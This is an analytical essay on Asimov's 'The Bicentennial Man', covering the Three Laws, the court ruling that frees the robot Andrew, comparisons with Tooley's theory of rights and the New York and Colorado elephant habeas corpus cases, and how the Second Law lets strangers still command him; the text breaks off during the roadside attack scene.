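# Andrew Martin's Legal Freedom in "The Bicentennial Man" and the Three Laws That Still Bind Him

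## The story, the Three Laws and Andrew's place as property

Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976) is a science fiction novelette about a household robot, Andrew Martin, who asks for his freedom, wins it in court, and spends the rest of his two-hundred-year life trying to be legally recognized as a man. Asimov had been writing about robots since 1939, and nearly all the robots in those stories obey the same Three Laws, which engineers build into their brains. Andrew still obeys them after the court frees him, including the law that he must obey human beings.

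In January 1975 a science fiction fan, Naomi Gordon, proposed an anthology for the 1976 bicentennial of the United States, with every story built around the phrase "the bicentennial man". Andrew Liptak's *The Semisesquicentennial Man* (2026) tells the history largely in Asimov's own words. Asimov did not want to write about 1976, so he chose a two-hundredth birthday, which called for either a very long-lived man or a robot. The project failed after Gordon had family and medical troubles, some writers never delivered, and some of the stories that did arrive were not good enough. Asimov returned his advance and gave the story to the editor Judy-Lynn del Rey, who published it in *Stellar-2* in February 1976. She made small changes to the text, which Asimov reversed when he collected the story later that year in *The Bicentennial Man and Other Stories*. It won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards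 for best novelette. Robert Silverberg later expanded it into a novel, *The Positronic Man* (1992), and a film followed in 1999.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson reports in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005) that Asimov told her in conversation how the novelette came to be commissioned. She thinks readers need to know this because she takes the novelette to be as much about American history as about robots.

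### The Three Laws and their order

Asimov opens the story with the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires it to obey orders from human beings, except where an order would conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, as long as doing so does not conflict with the other two.

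The exceptions rank the Laws, as a few invented cases show. If a man orders a robot to strike his neighbour, the robot refuses, because the First Law outranks the Second. If he orders it to walk into a furnace, it obeys, because the Second Law outranks the Third and no human being gets hurt. If a child is about to fall into the furnace while the robot is under orders to stand still, the robot disobeys and, if necessary, destroys itself to save the child. With no orders and nobody in danger, it keeps away from the furnace, as the Third Law requires.

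Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey any human being, not just its owner. It does not allow the robot to refuse an order that would harm only the robot.

Asimov and his editor at *Astounding*, John W. Campbell, each gave the other most of the credit for the Laws, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Asimov, Isaac*. The Laws began to appear in "Liar!" in 1941, and Asimov first set out all three in "Runaround" in 1942. His introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982) shows why he wanted them. He had grown tired of stories in which the robot is a menace, and he meant his own first robot story to be of the other kind he knew, in which cruel people mistreat a lovable robot. While writing it, he began to see robots as "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers", with safety features that kept them from being menaces and jobs to do, so that nobody need feel sorry for them.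 On this view, obedience is part of the product's specification.

The idea of robots as tools fits Andrew poorly, because he saves money to buy himself. Asimov seems to have felt that the story stood apart, since he placed it near the end of *The Complete Robot*, as the second of two stories under the heading "Two Climaxes".

### Why nobody can switch the Laws off

Asimov's robots have an artificial brain called the positronic brain. Asimov explained in *Cyborg* that he imagined it as a spongy alloy of platinum and iridium, which he chose because it is so inert. Andrew's brain is positronic, and near the end of his life he says that its pathways have lasted almost two centuries without perceptible change.

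Merton Mansky, chief robopsychologist at the regional offices of United States Robots and Mechanical Men, the corporation that made Andrew, tells Andrew's owner that the company builds everything around the Three Laws, which are therefore "incontrovertible". As Asimov's roboticists describe them, the Laws are not a separate list of instructions in Andrew's brain that a technician could find and delete.

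*Asimov on building robots without the First Law* (2023) reproduces a passage from Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel* that gives a fuller account. The detective asks a roboticist, Dr. Gerrigel, why nobody can build a robot without the First Law. Gerrigel answers that designing even a slightly new brain can occupy a factory's whole research staff for up to a year, and that it would take longer if they didn't start from a standard basic theory, which includes the Three Laws. Building a brain without the Laws would mean starting again from a different theory, which Gerrigel estimates would take fifty years.

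Asimov was not consistent about this. In the earlier story "Little Lost Robot", the company builds several robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction, so at least one of his fictional manufacturers could vary a Law at the design stage. But a design change would not help a robot who already exists, and nobody in *The Bicentennial Man* proposes taking the Laws out of Andrew. The story also gives a reason to think this would make little sense. When Andrew later wants a new body, his lawyer tells the corporation that the brain is the seat of his personality and the one part that nobody can replace "without creating a new robot". If that is right, fitting a brain without the Second Law would create a different robot who did not have to obey, rather than freeing Andrew.

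The people who have authority over Andrew cannot change the Laws. A judge cannot strike down the Second Law, because it is not actually a statute. An owner cannot release a robot from it by telling the robot to stop obeying orders, because that instruction is itself an order.

### A robot who carves

Andrew comes to the Martin house to work as a valet, butler and lady's maid. Household robots are still rare, and Gerald Martin, whom Andrew calls Sir, qualifies to own one only because he sits in the Regional Legislature. Martin has a wife and two daughters. Andrew calls the younger daughter, Amanda, Little Miss all her life. His serial number begins with NDR, and she turns the letters into "Andrew" because she cannot manage them.

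Little Miss is also the first to have Andrew carve. Her sister has received a pendant for her birthday, and Little Miss wants one too, so she gives Andrew a piece of wood and a kitchen knife and orders him to make it. He carves an original geometric design that fits the grain of the wood. Sir does not believe it at first, so he gives Andrew a larger piece and an electric knife and watches him work. After that, Andrew no longer waits at table. He reads about furniture design on Sir's orders and learns to make cabinets and desks. He tells Sir that he enjoys the work. When Sir questions the word, Andrew explains that the work makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily, which seems to him to fit the way Sir uses "enjoy".

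Sir takes Andrew to see Mansky, who assumes that something is wrong and offers a replacement. After seeing one of Andrew's carvings, Mansky can explain his talent only in part. The mathematics of positronic pathways allows only approximate solutions, and the company has recently been trying generalized pathways, a loosely specified design that leaves room for abilities nobody planned. Mansky calls Andrew's gift "the luck of the draw" and doubts that he could produce it again. Robot design is less exact here than in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), where the robopsychologist Susan Calvin learns as a young woman to design brains whose responses to a given stimulus an expert can accurately predict.

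Mansky admits that the solutions are approximate, but in the next sentence he calls the Three Laws incontrovertible. Andrew could therefore begin to carve, to feel enjoyment and eventually to want freedom without anyone having intended it, while his obedience was designed. The company later replaced generalized pathways with more precise ones, and Andrew remained the only robot of his type.

Andrew also reads. Pleading for his freedom, Little Miss tells her father that Andrew has read everything in the library. She may be exaggerating, since many years later Andrew's own books are mostly about woodworking, art and furniture, and none are about language or human behavior. But he looks up the word "artist" when she applies it to him, and the two of them discuss freedom for years before he dares to raise it with Sir.

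### What it meant to own him

Little Miss objects when Sir gives Andrew's carvings away. She says people should pay for them and the money should go to the artist. Sir has an offer of two hundred and fifty dollars for one small plaque, and some of the chairs have sold for five hundred. By the time Sir consults his lawyer, there is two hundred thousand dollars in the bank, half of it in an account under the name of Andrew Martin.

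Sir wants to know whether this is legal. The lawyer, Feingold, can find no precedent. He suggests a trust to handle the money and otherwise advises Sir to do nothing and wait for somebody to sue. Andrew uses his share to pay for repairs and improvements to his body, and still has nearly six hundred thousand dollars when he offers all of it to Sir for his freedom. Sir calls the money Andrew's. Andrew replies that it is his only because Sir chose to give it to him, and that he does not believe the law would have stopped Sir from keeping it all.

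Liptak writes that Andrew makes this request to the family's matriarch. In the novelette he makes it to Sir, and he has little choice, because Sir owns him and is the only person who can take the matter to court for him.

Andrew was still there to ask for his freedom because U.S. Robots had sold him outright, "through some mischance", as a later president of the company puts it with evident regret. In later years the company leased its robots, and customers had to agree that it could call them in after twenty-five years and replace them with newer models. If Andrew had been on lease, the company would have replaced him long before. Mansky asked nine times to have him back to study. Sir refused each time, and he also refused to let anyone touch the positronic pathways when Andrew's body went in for improvement.

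Sir made all of these decisions, and they were kind. Andrew asks for his freedom after about thirty years in the house, about five years longer than a robot would have lasted under the later lease terms. With a less affectionate owner or an ordinary lease, he would never have come to want anything from a court.

### The people and the dates

George, Little Miss's son, is a small child when Andrew seeks his freedom. He later becomes a lawyer in Feingold's firm, which becomes Feingold and Martin. George's son Paul joins the same firm and argues with U.S. Robots over Andrew's new body.

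Asimov gives no calendar dates, but he includes enough ages and spans of years in the dialogue and narration to outline the chronology.

| Years since manufacture | Event | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Andrew joins the Martin household | |
| About 30 | He asks for freedom; a regional court grants it, and the World Court eventually upholds the decision | For "thirty years" people have talked freely in front of him |
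| Over 75 | Two young men attack him on his way to the library | George's figure for Andrew's time with the family |
| Some 7 years after the attack | A law restricts orders that harm robots; Little Miss dies the same day | She is just past 83 after the attack and dies at 90 |
| About 100 | He moves into an android body | He places his visit to Mansky "nearly a century" back |
| 150 | U.S. Robots holds a dinner for the "Sesquicentennial Robot" | Stated |
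| About 173 | He asks to be a human being in law | Andrew's own figure, to his lawyer |
| 200 | The World President declares him a man, and he dies | Stated; an operation about a year earlier has made him mortal |

Roughly four decades separate the regional court's decision, here called the freedom ruling, from the attack. This is an estimate, because about forty-five years pass between Andrew's request and the attack, and the case must have taken some of that time, though Asimov does not say how much. The family's ages fit the estimate well enough. George is a new baby shortly before the request and well past the age for a fight when the attack happens. Little Miss, at eighty-three, would have been about seven when Andrew came to the house, young enough to want a pendant because her sister had one.

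During those decades Andrew lives in a small house of his own, takes commissions, and works harder than he did as property. He also still follows the Three Laws, as Anderson notes in her summary of the story.

Before the ruling, other people had two kinds of power over Andrew. Sir, as his owner, could have sold him, sent him back to the factory or kept his earnings without anyone's permission, and every human being could give him orders. The first power rested on property law, which a court can alter, but the second rested on the design of his platinum-iridium brain. When Little Miss assures Sir after the ruling that the Three Laws still hold, he asks, "Then how is he free?" Sir is in a bad temper, but he raises a fair question about what a court changes when it frees a being that cannot disobey.

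## The court's reason for freeing Andrew

The case began when Andrew offered Sir nearly six hundred thousand dollars for his freedom. Sir took the request as a personal affront. He flushed, said "For God's sake!" and stalked off. Little Miss had to persuade him, and she did it with Andrew in the room. The case was already over when Sir asked how Andrew could be free.

Little Miss first presents Andrew's request for freedom as a small one. She says he will stay and remain loyal because he can't help it, and all he wants is "a form of words". When Sir objects that a robot doesn't know what freedom is, she makes a more ambitious argument, that Andrew reacts to abstractions just as she and her father do. She doesn't know what Andrew feels inside, but she doesn't know what her father feels inside either, and she asks what more anyone could want from another than reactions like their own.

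Little Miss is raising what philosophers call the problem of other minds. We see what other people do and infer what they feel. This is a good reply to Sir, who is certain of Andrew's ignorance without having asked him anything, but it proves less than she would like. She has reason to think her father's anger feels like hers because they are the same kind of creature, with the same kind of brain, and that reason doesn't apply to Andrew.

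Sir doesn't dispute her point, but he says angrily that the courts won't agree with her. He warns Andrew that a court considering his freedom will also look into his bank account, and may decide that a robot has no right to earn money. Andrew replies that even the chance of freedom is worth the money.

### The hearing

People whom Asimov does not identify bring a class action to stop the emancipation. The regional attorney who represents them makes only one argument, which he repeats several times. He says that the word "freedom" has no meaning when applied to a robot, and that only a human being can be free.

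The attorney claims both that it means nothing to call Andrew free and that only human beings can be free. These claims conflict. If it meant nothing to say that Andrew is free, it would also mean nothing to say that he is not, yet the attorney obviously believes that Andrew is not free and cannot be. So he has to rely on the second claim. In the part of the hearing that Asimov gives, the attorney never explains what about human beings makes it true.

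Little Miss then asks to speak. She tells the court that she is no lawyer, and answers the claim that freedom would mean nothing by asking what it would mean for Andrew in particular. In some ways, she says, he is already free. For at least twenty years, nobody in the family has ordered him to do anything they thought he might not do of his own accord. But they could order him to do anything, as harshly as they liked, and she asks why they should have that power when he has served them so long and earned them so much. She argues that he owes them nothing more and that they are in his debt. If the law forbade them to keep him in involuntary servitude, he would go on serving them voluntarily. Freeing him would therefore be "a trick of words only", but it would give Andrew everything and take nothing from the family.

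Little Miss tells the court that the family can give Andrew orders because he is a machine that belongs to them. This is wrong, and the mistake matters later. Andrew obeys them because of the Second Law, and he would obey a stranger too. At home she had told her father that Andrew's loyalty was built in, but nobody mentions the Three Laws in court. As a result, no one tells the judge that the family will still have this power after he rules.

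The judge seems to be holding back a smile when he answers her. He says he sees her point and that no binding law or precedent prevents him from freeing Andrew, but there is an "unspoken assumption that only a man may enjoy freedom". He can make new law, subject to reversal by a higher court, but he cannot lightly go against that assumption. He turns to Andrew, who has not yet spoken, and is startled by how human Andrew's voice sounds.

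The judge asks Andrew why he wants to be free and how it will matter to him. Andrew asks whether the judge would wish to be a slave. The judge objects that Andrew isn't a slave but a perfectly good robot, even a genius of a robot, and asks what more he could do if he were free. Andrew says perhaps no more than he does now, "but with greater joy". He then responds to the attorney's claim that only a human being can be free. It seems to Andrew that only someone who wishes for freedom can be free, and he wishes for it.

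The judge's question makes sense if freedom is a matter of what a person can do. On that view Andrew has very little to gain, since Little Miss has just testified that nobody gets in his way. Andrew concedes this but still wants his freedom. Philosophers disagree about whether an unused power to command someone makes that person less free, but the judge does not have to settle that question to see that Andrew has thought about it.

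### The sentence that frees him

Andrew's last remark decides the case. The judge rules that nobody has a right to refuse freedom to "any object with a mind advanced enough to grasp the concept" if it also wants to be free. The World Court eventually upholds the ruling, but Asimov does not give its reasons.

In this sentence, the judge does not mention any of Little Miss's arguments about long service, a debt, or how little the family stands to lose. A lazy robot with no savings would have as good a claim as Andrew if it understood freedom and wanted it. Andrew had asked to buy his freedom, as some enslaved people once did, but the ruling does not depend on payment. Sir takes the money afterwards only because Andrew will not feel free otherwise.

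How the judge got from Andrew's remark to his own rule is less clear than it looks. Three people in the courtroom have now proposed a principle:

- The attorney: if something can be free, it is a human being.
- Andrew: if something can be free, it wishes for freedom.
- The judge: if something has a mind that grasps freedom and desires it, nobody has the right to deny it freedom.

The attorney and Andrew each give a necessary condition for being free, and both could be right, since a being might have to be human and also wish for freedom. Andrew's principle doesn't establish that he can be free, because wishing for freedom could be necessary without being sufficient. The judge treats wishing for freedom and understanding it as together sufficient. He also changes the question slightly, from who can be free to who may deny freedom to whom. If nobody has a right to deny Andrew his freedom, then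 everybody has a duty not to deny it, which is much the same as Andrew having a right to it.

Asimov says only that Andrew's statement "cued" the judge, so readers have to guess how it led to the ruling. The most charitable guess is roughly that the judge had to decide whether people have a claim to freedom because they are human or because they understand and want it. Earlier cases couldn't settle this, since everyone known to understand and want freedom was human, and a table or a lawnmower met neither condition. Andrew understands and wants freedom but isn't human, and the attorney gives the judge no reason to make being human the test. This is a respectable way to reason, though a better opponent would have argued that both conditions are needed and made the judge explain why not.

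Andrew's principle that one must wish for freedom to be capable of it may well be false, since a contented woman who has never thought about freedom is surely capable of being free. But the judge does not need this principle, because he rules only on minds that understand freedom and want it. His ruling would help neither a robot that understood freedom but didn't want it nor that robot's owner. The attorney could still try his old assumption in such a case.

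The judge writes "any object" and does not call Andrew a person, let alone a human being. More than a century later, Andrew is still asking for that recognition.

### Tooley on what it takes to have a right

The closest parallel in philosophy to the judge's rule comes from Tooley (1972). In *Abortion and Infanticide*, he works out what a thing must be like to have a right to life by asking what any right involves.

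If a man asks a friend to smash his watch, the friend does not violate the man's right to the watch by smashing it. Other people's obligations therefore seem to depend on what the owner of the right wants. Tooley's first attempt at an account of rights is roughly that A has a right to X if, supposing A desires X, others have a prima facie obligation not to deprive A of it. A prima facie obligation is one that holds unless something weightier overrides it.

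Tooley sees that this account has a problem with machines. A machine might look for an electrical outlet when its batteries run down. If "desire" describes only behavior, the machine desires to be recharged, and it could have rights. But Tooley thinks it is a conceptual truth that things without consciousness cannot have rights, so he also requires A to be a subject of experiences and other mental states, and to be capable of desiring X.

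Tooley holds that to want something is to want a certain proposition to be true, and that nobody can want this without having the concepts needed to understand the proposition. So a creature cannot want to go on existing as a subject of experiences unless it has the concept of such a subject and believes that it is one. Newborn babies do not have that concept. Tooley concludes that they have no right to life, but that adult cats, dogs and polar bears quite possibly have one.

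If the same reasoning applies to freedom, Andrew can have a right to it only if he is conscious and can want it, and he can want it only if he has the concept. The judge's requirement that a being grasp the concept of freedom therefore looks redundant on Tooley's account, since any being that desires freedom must already grasp it. The requirement is still useful in court, because a judge who looked only for behaviour like that of a bird beating its wings against a cage might mistake wanting to get out for a desire for freedom.

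Anderson thinks that Asimov's judge was "cued" by the criterion Tooley proposed. She takes it from a later text of Tooley's, which she dates to 1994, where he writes that an entity cannot have a right unless it can have "some interest" that the right would further. She explains this to mean that one must be capable of desiring something to have a right to it. Andrew desires freedom and tells the judge so, and the judge rules for him.

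She is right that the judge's rule and Tooley's account have a lot in common, but the judge goes further. For Tooley, understanding and wanting something are necessary for having a right to it, but not sufficient. A man may understand what a car is and want his neighbour's without having any right to it. Tooley's account allows for this because a right also involves an obligation on other people, which wanting the car does not create. To reach the judge's rule, one has to add that people ought not to withhold freedom from any being that understands it and wants it. Hardly anyone would deny this about adult humans who have done nothing wrong, but the court had to decide whether it was also true of a robot. Andrew's remark that only someone who wishes for freedom can be free is closer to Tooley's view than the judge's rule is, because it makes the wish only a necessary condition.

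Tooley does lean towards something like the judge's position on the right to life. He is inclined to think that having the concept of oneself as a continuing subject is sufficient for that right as well as necessary, although his argument about infanticide does not depend on its being sufficient.

He also requires only a capacity to desire freedom, whereas the judge speaks of minds that actually desire it. He thinks others can still violate the rights of people who are asleep, in a passing depression, or conditioned by their captors to want a life of slavery. His test is whether these people have the concepts they need to want the thing in question and would want it now if it weren't for their condition.

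Anderson quotes the ruling twice but leaves out the words "with a mind" the second time. Those words matter because without them, it would be easier to read the ruling as covering anything that behaves as though it understood freedom and wanted it. Tooley likewise brought consciousness into his account to exclude the machine that searches for an electrical outlet.

Tooley's paper also contains a shorter argument for Andrew's freedom, which Anderson does not use. In explaining why slavery was an easier moral question than abortion, Tooley offers a principle he expects most people to accept: no organism that has experiences, can think and use language, and has harmed no one should be made a slave. Andrew is not an organism, and one can doubt that he has experiences, but he meets the other conditions. The principle does not mention wanting freedom, so if the judge had started from it, he would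 not have needed to ask Andrew what he wished for.

### Infants

Babies are a problem for any view that bases rights on desires. A baby has no concept of freedom, so if Tooley's account covers freedom, a baby has no right to it. Yet most people would say that a kidnapper wrongs the baby as well as the parents.

Tooley comes close to this problem in a footnote about a young child who inherits an estate. He is inclined to say that the child has no right to the estate now but will have one once mature, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. One could say the same about a baby's freedom: the baby has no right to it yet, but nobody else may own the baby. In practice that protects the baby quite well, though it is odd to say that the baby has no claim of its own to stay with its parents.

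Babies do not meet the judge's condition for freedom, but they keep whatever freedom the law already gave them, because his condition is sufficient but not necessary. This leaves the law in his region with two ways to be entitled to freedom. Human beings are born entitled to it, while everything else has to show that it understands freedom and wants it. The attorney was wrong that only human beings can be free, but being human is still enough after the ruling, and the judge has not said why.

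A robot that failed the judge's test might still have other rights. Tooley thinks that each right has its own requirements. In his view, a newborn kitten may have no right to life but still have a right not to be tortured, because it can want a sensation to stop. A robot too simple to understand freedom might have a right not to be treated cruelly for the same reason, if it could feel anything.

### How the judge could know

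A robot could be built to play a recording of the words "I wish for freedom" whenever a judge asked it a question. It would not be a counterexample to the ruling, because it would have no mind and desire nothing, and so would fail the test. But a judge would have difficulty telling it apart from Andrew. Anderson writes that in real life it would not be easy to convince a sceptic, because however well a robot behaved and whatever it said, some people would claim that somebody had simply "programmed" it to do so.

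That word can mean more than one thing. If a programmer wrote the sentence and told the machine when to produce it, the sentence is no evidence of what the machine wants. But the sceptic may mean only that a robot's desires come from the way somebody built it. Human desires also have causes, in genes and upbringing, and we still accept that a prisoner really wants to go home.

The story contains good reasons to doubt that anyone deliberately gave Andrew his wish for freedom. U.S. Robots had no motive to make him want it, and even his carving surprised the company's robopsychologist. But the judge does not seem to have heard any of this. No one from the company testifies in the courtroom scene, and no expert explains how a positronic brain works.

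The judge had fairly little evidence. Little Miss told him about Andrew's work, said the family no longer gave Andrew orders, and said freedom would mean much to him. She didn't mention the years of conversation and the books, which she had described to her father. The judge had also heard that Andrew was a remarkable artist, which bears on his intelligence but hardly on what he wants.

Andrew's willingness to risk six hundred thousand dollars is better evidence that he wanted freedom than his saying so. He went ahead after Sir warned him that he might lose everything. The judge presumably knew of the offer, because the case was about a robot buying its freedom. The money was worth something to Andrew even though he didn't eat, because he had been paying for his own repairs.

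Andrew's answers gave the judge good evidence that he understood what he was asking for. When Andrew asked whether the judge would wish to be a slave, he was applying the idea to somebody else's life, which takes more than recognizing a word. When he said that he might do no more than before but would do it with greater joy, he was separating being free from having more things to do. The judge had assumed that these were the same, so Andrew was not just repeating an idea from the question. Anderson reads the remark about slavery as part of Asimov's attempt to convince readers that Andrew can suffer, and she admits that this is a bit of a stretch. The remark seems much stronger as evidence of understanding. However, the conversation was very short, and nobody cross-examined him.

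The opposing attorney focused on one argument and didn't ask whether Little Miss had ordered Andrew to ask for his freedom. Andrew has to obey human beings, and she told her father that she "made" Andrew put the matter to him. But her account suggests that the wish was Andrew's own, since he had been talking about it for years and she seems only to have ended the delay.

The judge could even have used the Second Law to order Andrew to tell the truth. A robot must obey that order, at least when the truth would hurt nobody, while no court can be sure that a human witness will. Andrew's answer would have established whether he believed that he wished for freedom, but not whether he was right about himself. He had picked up the word "enjoy" from the way Sir used it, and he may have learned "wish" in the same way.

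Children also learn such words by listening to other people, so the argument Little Miss made at home applies here. It doesn't prove that Andrew has desires, but anyone who rejects the evidence that he does would have to say what better evidence there is about people. The only serious answer is that other people have bodies and brains like one's own. Someone who insists on that will never accept that a robot wants anything, whatever it says or does, so no robot could pass the judge's test, which in practice is the attorney's position. The judge freed Andrew because of what he said, and so accepted that conduct can be enough to show that a robot wants something.

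### Six elephants in real courts

In recent years two American courts have had to decide whether an animal can ask for its liberty. In both cases the Nonhuman Rights Project used habeas corpus, an old procedure by which a court makes a captor justify holding someone.

The New York case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The organization wanted the court to send her to a sanctuary. Its experts described elephants as self-aware, empathetic and good at solving problems, with long memories. They also called elephants autonomous, meaning that elephants direct their own behaviour by some internal process instead of merely reacting. Autonomy in this sense requires less than governing oneself by one's own reasons and values. Happy was the first elephant known to have recognized her reflection in a mirror. Nobody seriously disputed her intelligence, and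 the New York judges had far more evidence about her mind than Asimov's judge had about Andrew's.

Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022), writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, held that autonomy and intelligence did not entitle Happy, an elephant, to a writ of habeas corpus. The writ, she wrote, protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans" with liberty rights that the law recognizes. Asimov's judge had called this an unspoken assumption, and DiFiore's opinion stated it explicitly. She also reasoned that legal persons can usually bear duties as well as enjoy rights, while elephants cannot bear duties. Happy was asking to move from one form of confinement to another, but the writ is for people entitled to immediate release. A ruling in Happy's favour would also throw farming, medical research and even pet ownership into doubt, with no clear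 standard for deciding which species came next. DiFiore thought the legislature should decide on changes of that size.

Two judges dissented at length. Judge Wilson thought the majority had asked the wrong question. He agreed that Happy, an elephant, was not a person, but thought the court had to decide whether an elephant's confinement could ever be so unjust that the writ should be available. He denied that a being must bear duties in order to hold rights. A right exists where somebody else has a duty, he argued, and humans already have duties towards animals, just as they have towards small children, who can neither perform duties nor understand their rights. The lack of precedent did not trouble him, because courts had granted the writ to enslaved people whom the law treated as property, and those cases had also been new at the time. He would have sent Happy's case back for a hearing,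 where a judge could weigh the effects of confinement on her against its value to the zoo and to society, and he accepted that she might lose.

Judge Rivera went further and would have granted the writ. She argued that any autonomous being could invoke it, whatever its species, and that the majority had assumed its conclusion by reasoning that humans have the right to liberty because they are humans, who have liberty rights. The same objection applies to the attorney's argument in Asimov's courtroom, and it is hard to see how he could have answered it.

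DiFiore replied that Rivera never defined autonomy and that Wilson's weighing would depend on each judge's own values. She asked whether dogs or pigs would qualify if elephants do and ants do not. She also called the dissenters' comparison with enslaved people, women and children odious, although both dissenters had said plainly that they were not equating these people with elephants. Her argument about consequences is much stronger than her argument about humanity. Wilson replied to it that habeas corpus works case by case, so freeing one elephant would free only that elephant. Asimov's judge could not have given the same reply, because he wrote a rule for "any object" with a suitable mind, even though he had only a single unusual robot before him.

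That rule would probably not have helped Happy. The experts wrote that elephants in general can direct their own behaviour and grieve for their dead, but they did not claim that Happy had a concept of freedom. The judge who freed Andrew required more understanding than either dissenter did, and his ruling does not settle whether an elephant or a baby would qualify for freedom.

Colorado's case came three years later and concerned five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court upheld a lower court's dismissal of the petition. The vote was 6–0, according to the ABA Journal, and Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person". Because an elephant is not, the five had no standing to bring the claim, however sophisticated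 they might be. Wilson had thought the question of personhood irrelevant, and Asimov's judge avoided it by writing about objects and minds.

The Colorado justices gave another reason in their summary, which ArcaMax quotes. Even if the elephants were persons, the organization had not shown that their confinement was unlawful, because the law permits zoos to keep and display animals this way. The same reasoning could have defeated Andrew's case, because Sir had bought him and was entitled to own him, and no statute provided a way for a robot to become free. But Asimov's judge concluded that he could fill this gap in the law.

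## How orders still bind Andrew, and the attack on the way to the library

After the ruling, Sir tells Andrew to choose his own jobs and says he will give him no more orders except one: "Do as you please." But Sir can promise only for himself, and he is giving up a power the family stopped using long ago. Strangers can still give Andrew orders, as two of them do some forty years later when he is on his way to the library.

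### What counts as an order

The Second Law gives an owner no priority over a stranger. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis for computer professionals, Clarke (1993) points out that this is unusual, because people normally assume that a machine is there to serve its owner. An owner can order a robot to put him first, but somebody else can countermand that order.

Asimov states the Law more narrowly in a recording that opens HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), where he says that a robot must obey orders from "qualified personnel". If Andrew's brain had contained that limit, he could have ignored orders from most strangers, and probably from the Martins' daughters, who learn early on how to command him.

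The girls want Andrew to play with them when he has housework to do. Miss, the elder, orders him to play and reminds him that he must follow orders. Andrew replies that a prior order from Sir must surely take precedence. Miss says her father only "hoped" Andrew would take care of the cleaning, which is "not much of an order", and orders him again. She seems to get her way, since Asimov writes that the girls kept Andrew from his work half the time.

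Andrew had taken Sir's hope as an order, so people can bind him without using the imperative. But it was a weak order, and Miss's plain command outweighed it even though she gave it later and was a child. Andrew doesn't explain whether he initially put Sir's order first because it came earlier or because it came from Sir. Sir did not mind about the cleaning, so the episode doesn't show whether a firm order from him would have outweighed his daughter's.

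The earlier story "Runaround" explains how one order can be weaker than another. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, have sent a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, and he has not come back. Powell works out that each Law sets up a potential in the positronic brain, roughly a push in one direction, and that the robot follows the stronger push. Normally an order pushes harder than the Third Law. But Donovan gave this order casually, which made its push weak, and the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's Third Law because he was expensive. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, so the danger grows as Speedy gets closer, and the Third Law pushes him back harder. He ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two pushes are equal.

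In Asimov's early stories, the ranking of the Laws is not quite absolute. A casual order can fail against a strong drive for self-preservation, and the manufacturer can set the strength of that drive. Nothing in *The Bicentennial Man* suggests that anyone strengthened Andrew's Third Law, but the force of an order still matters. Andrew cannot stop the men who attack him "if they ordered him in a forceful enough manner not to resist", and near the end of the story a robot surgeon obeys Andrew partly because his order is so firm.

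A friendly remark can bind Andrew too. After the ruling, Little Miss's son asks Andrew to stop calling him Little Sir, because he says a free robot doesn't call anyone that. "I call you Andrew," he says. "You must call me George." He wants them to be equals, and he means "must" the way a host does when he says a guest must stay for dinner. But Asimov notes that the remark is phrased as an order, so Andrew calls him George. Andrew may have liked the change, but his obedience doesn't show that, since he would have obeyed even if he had hated it.

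### Disapproval and the first hundred feet

Andrew begins to wear clothes after Sir's death, starting with an old pair of George's trousers. Nobody forbids it, but George says that Andrew needs neither warmth nor modesty, and fails to hide a smile from him. That smile and the stares of his customers hold Andrew back. His built-in "program concerning his behavior to people" allows him to advance only by tiny steps, and open disapproval sets him back for months. He tends to wear less when he thinks Little Miss might visit, although she is his strongest supporter. He cannot resent the people who don't accept him as free, but he has some difficulty thinking about them.

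This program may have more to do with the First Law than the Second, which probably doesn't apply because a smile is at most a very weak order. Clarke quotes a passage from one of Asimov's later novels in which rejecting a friendly gesture counts as injuring a person, so at least some of Asimov's robots treat hurt feelings as harm. Andrew had put off asking for his freedom for years because he was afraid of hurting Sir. Asimov does not connect the program to any particular Law, but because of it, people can hold Andrew back for months without giving him an order or knowing that they have done it.

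Andrew decides to visit the town library because he has trouble following the way George talks, and his own books are no help. He feels that, as a free robot, he must not ask George for books. The decision excites him so much that he has to switch in an impedance coil to lower his electrical potential. He puts on a full costume with a shoulder chain of polished cedar. He would have preferred glitter plastic, but George had told him wood was more appropriate.

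A hundred feet from the house, "gathering resistance" stops Andrew. He switches the coil out again, but that doesn't help enough. He can go once he has returned home, written "I have gone to the library" on notepaper, and left it in plain view on his worktable.

Asimov never explains the resistance. Nobody had ordered Andrew to stay at home. The Third Law might have made him wary of an unfamiliar road, but that doesn't easily explain why writing a note would have ended the resistance. More likely, he could not walk away while the family didn't know where he was, perhaps because they would worry. If so, his case is a little like Speedy's, since the resistance grows the further he goes, but Andrew finds a way to remove the cause.

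George finds the note and goes looking for Andrew. He is about to turn back and hire a helicopter when he sees Andrew lying on the ground.

### Two men on the road

Andrew has studied a map, but the real landmarks don't look like the symbols on it, and he gets lost. By the time he decides to ask a robot for directions, none are in sight. Two men of about twenty come towards him across a field, and he politely asks them the way to the library.

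The men talk to each other about Andrew instead of answering him. One remarks that "it" is wearing clothes, and the taller man concludes that this must be the free robot from the old Martin place, the one nobody owns. He asks whether Andrew is the Martin robot, and Andrew gives his name. Later in the story Andrew says that he cannot lie, so he could not have claimed to have an owner nearby even if he had recognized the danger.

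The tall man tells him to take off his clothes. Andrew has not heard an order in that tone for so long that his Second Law circuits jam for a moment, and he hesitates. The man repeats the command and adds "I order you", and Andrew slowly undresses.

| Order | First Law | Second Law | Third Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take off your clothes | Allows it, since no human gets hurt | Obey | Does not apply, since it does him no damage | He hesitates, then undresses |
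| Stand on your head | Allows it | Obey, or at least try | Opposes it if he might damage himself, but gives way | He begins to object, then tries and falls heavily |
| Just lie there | Allows it, and forbids him to fight the men | Obey | Favours escape, but gives way | He lies still and does not signal to George |
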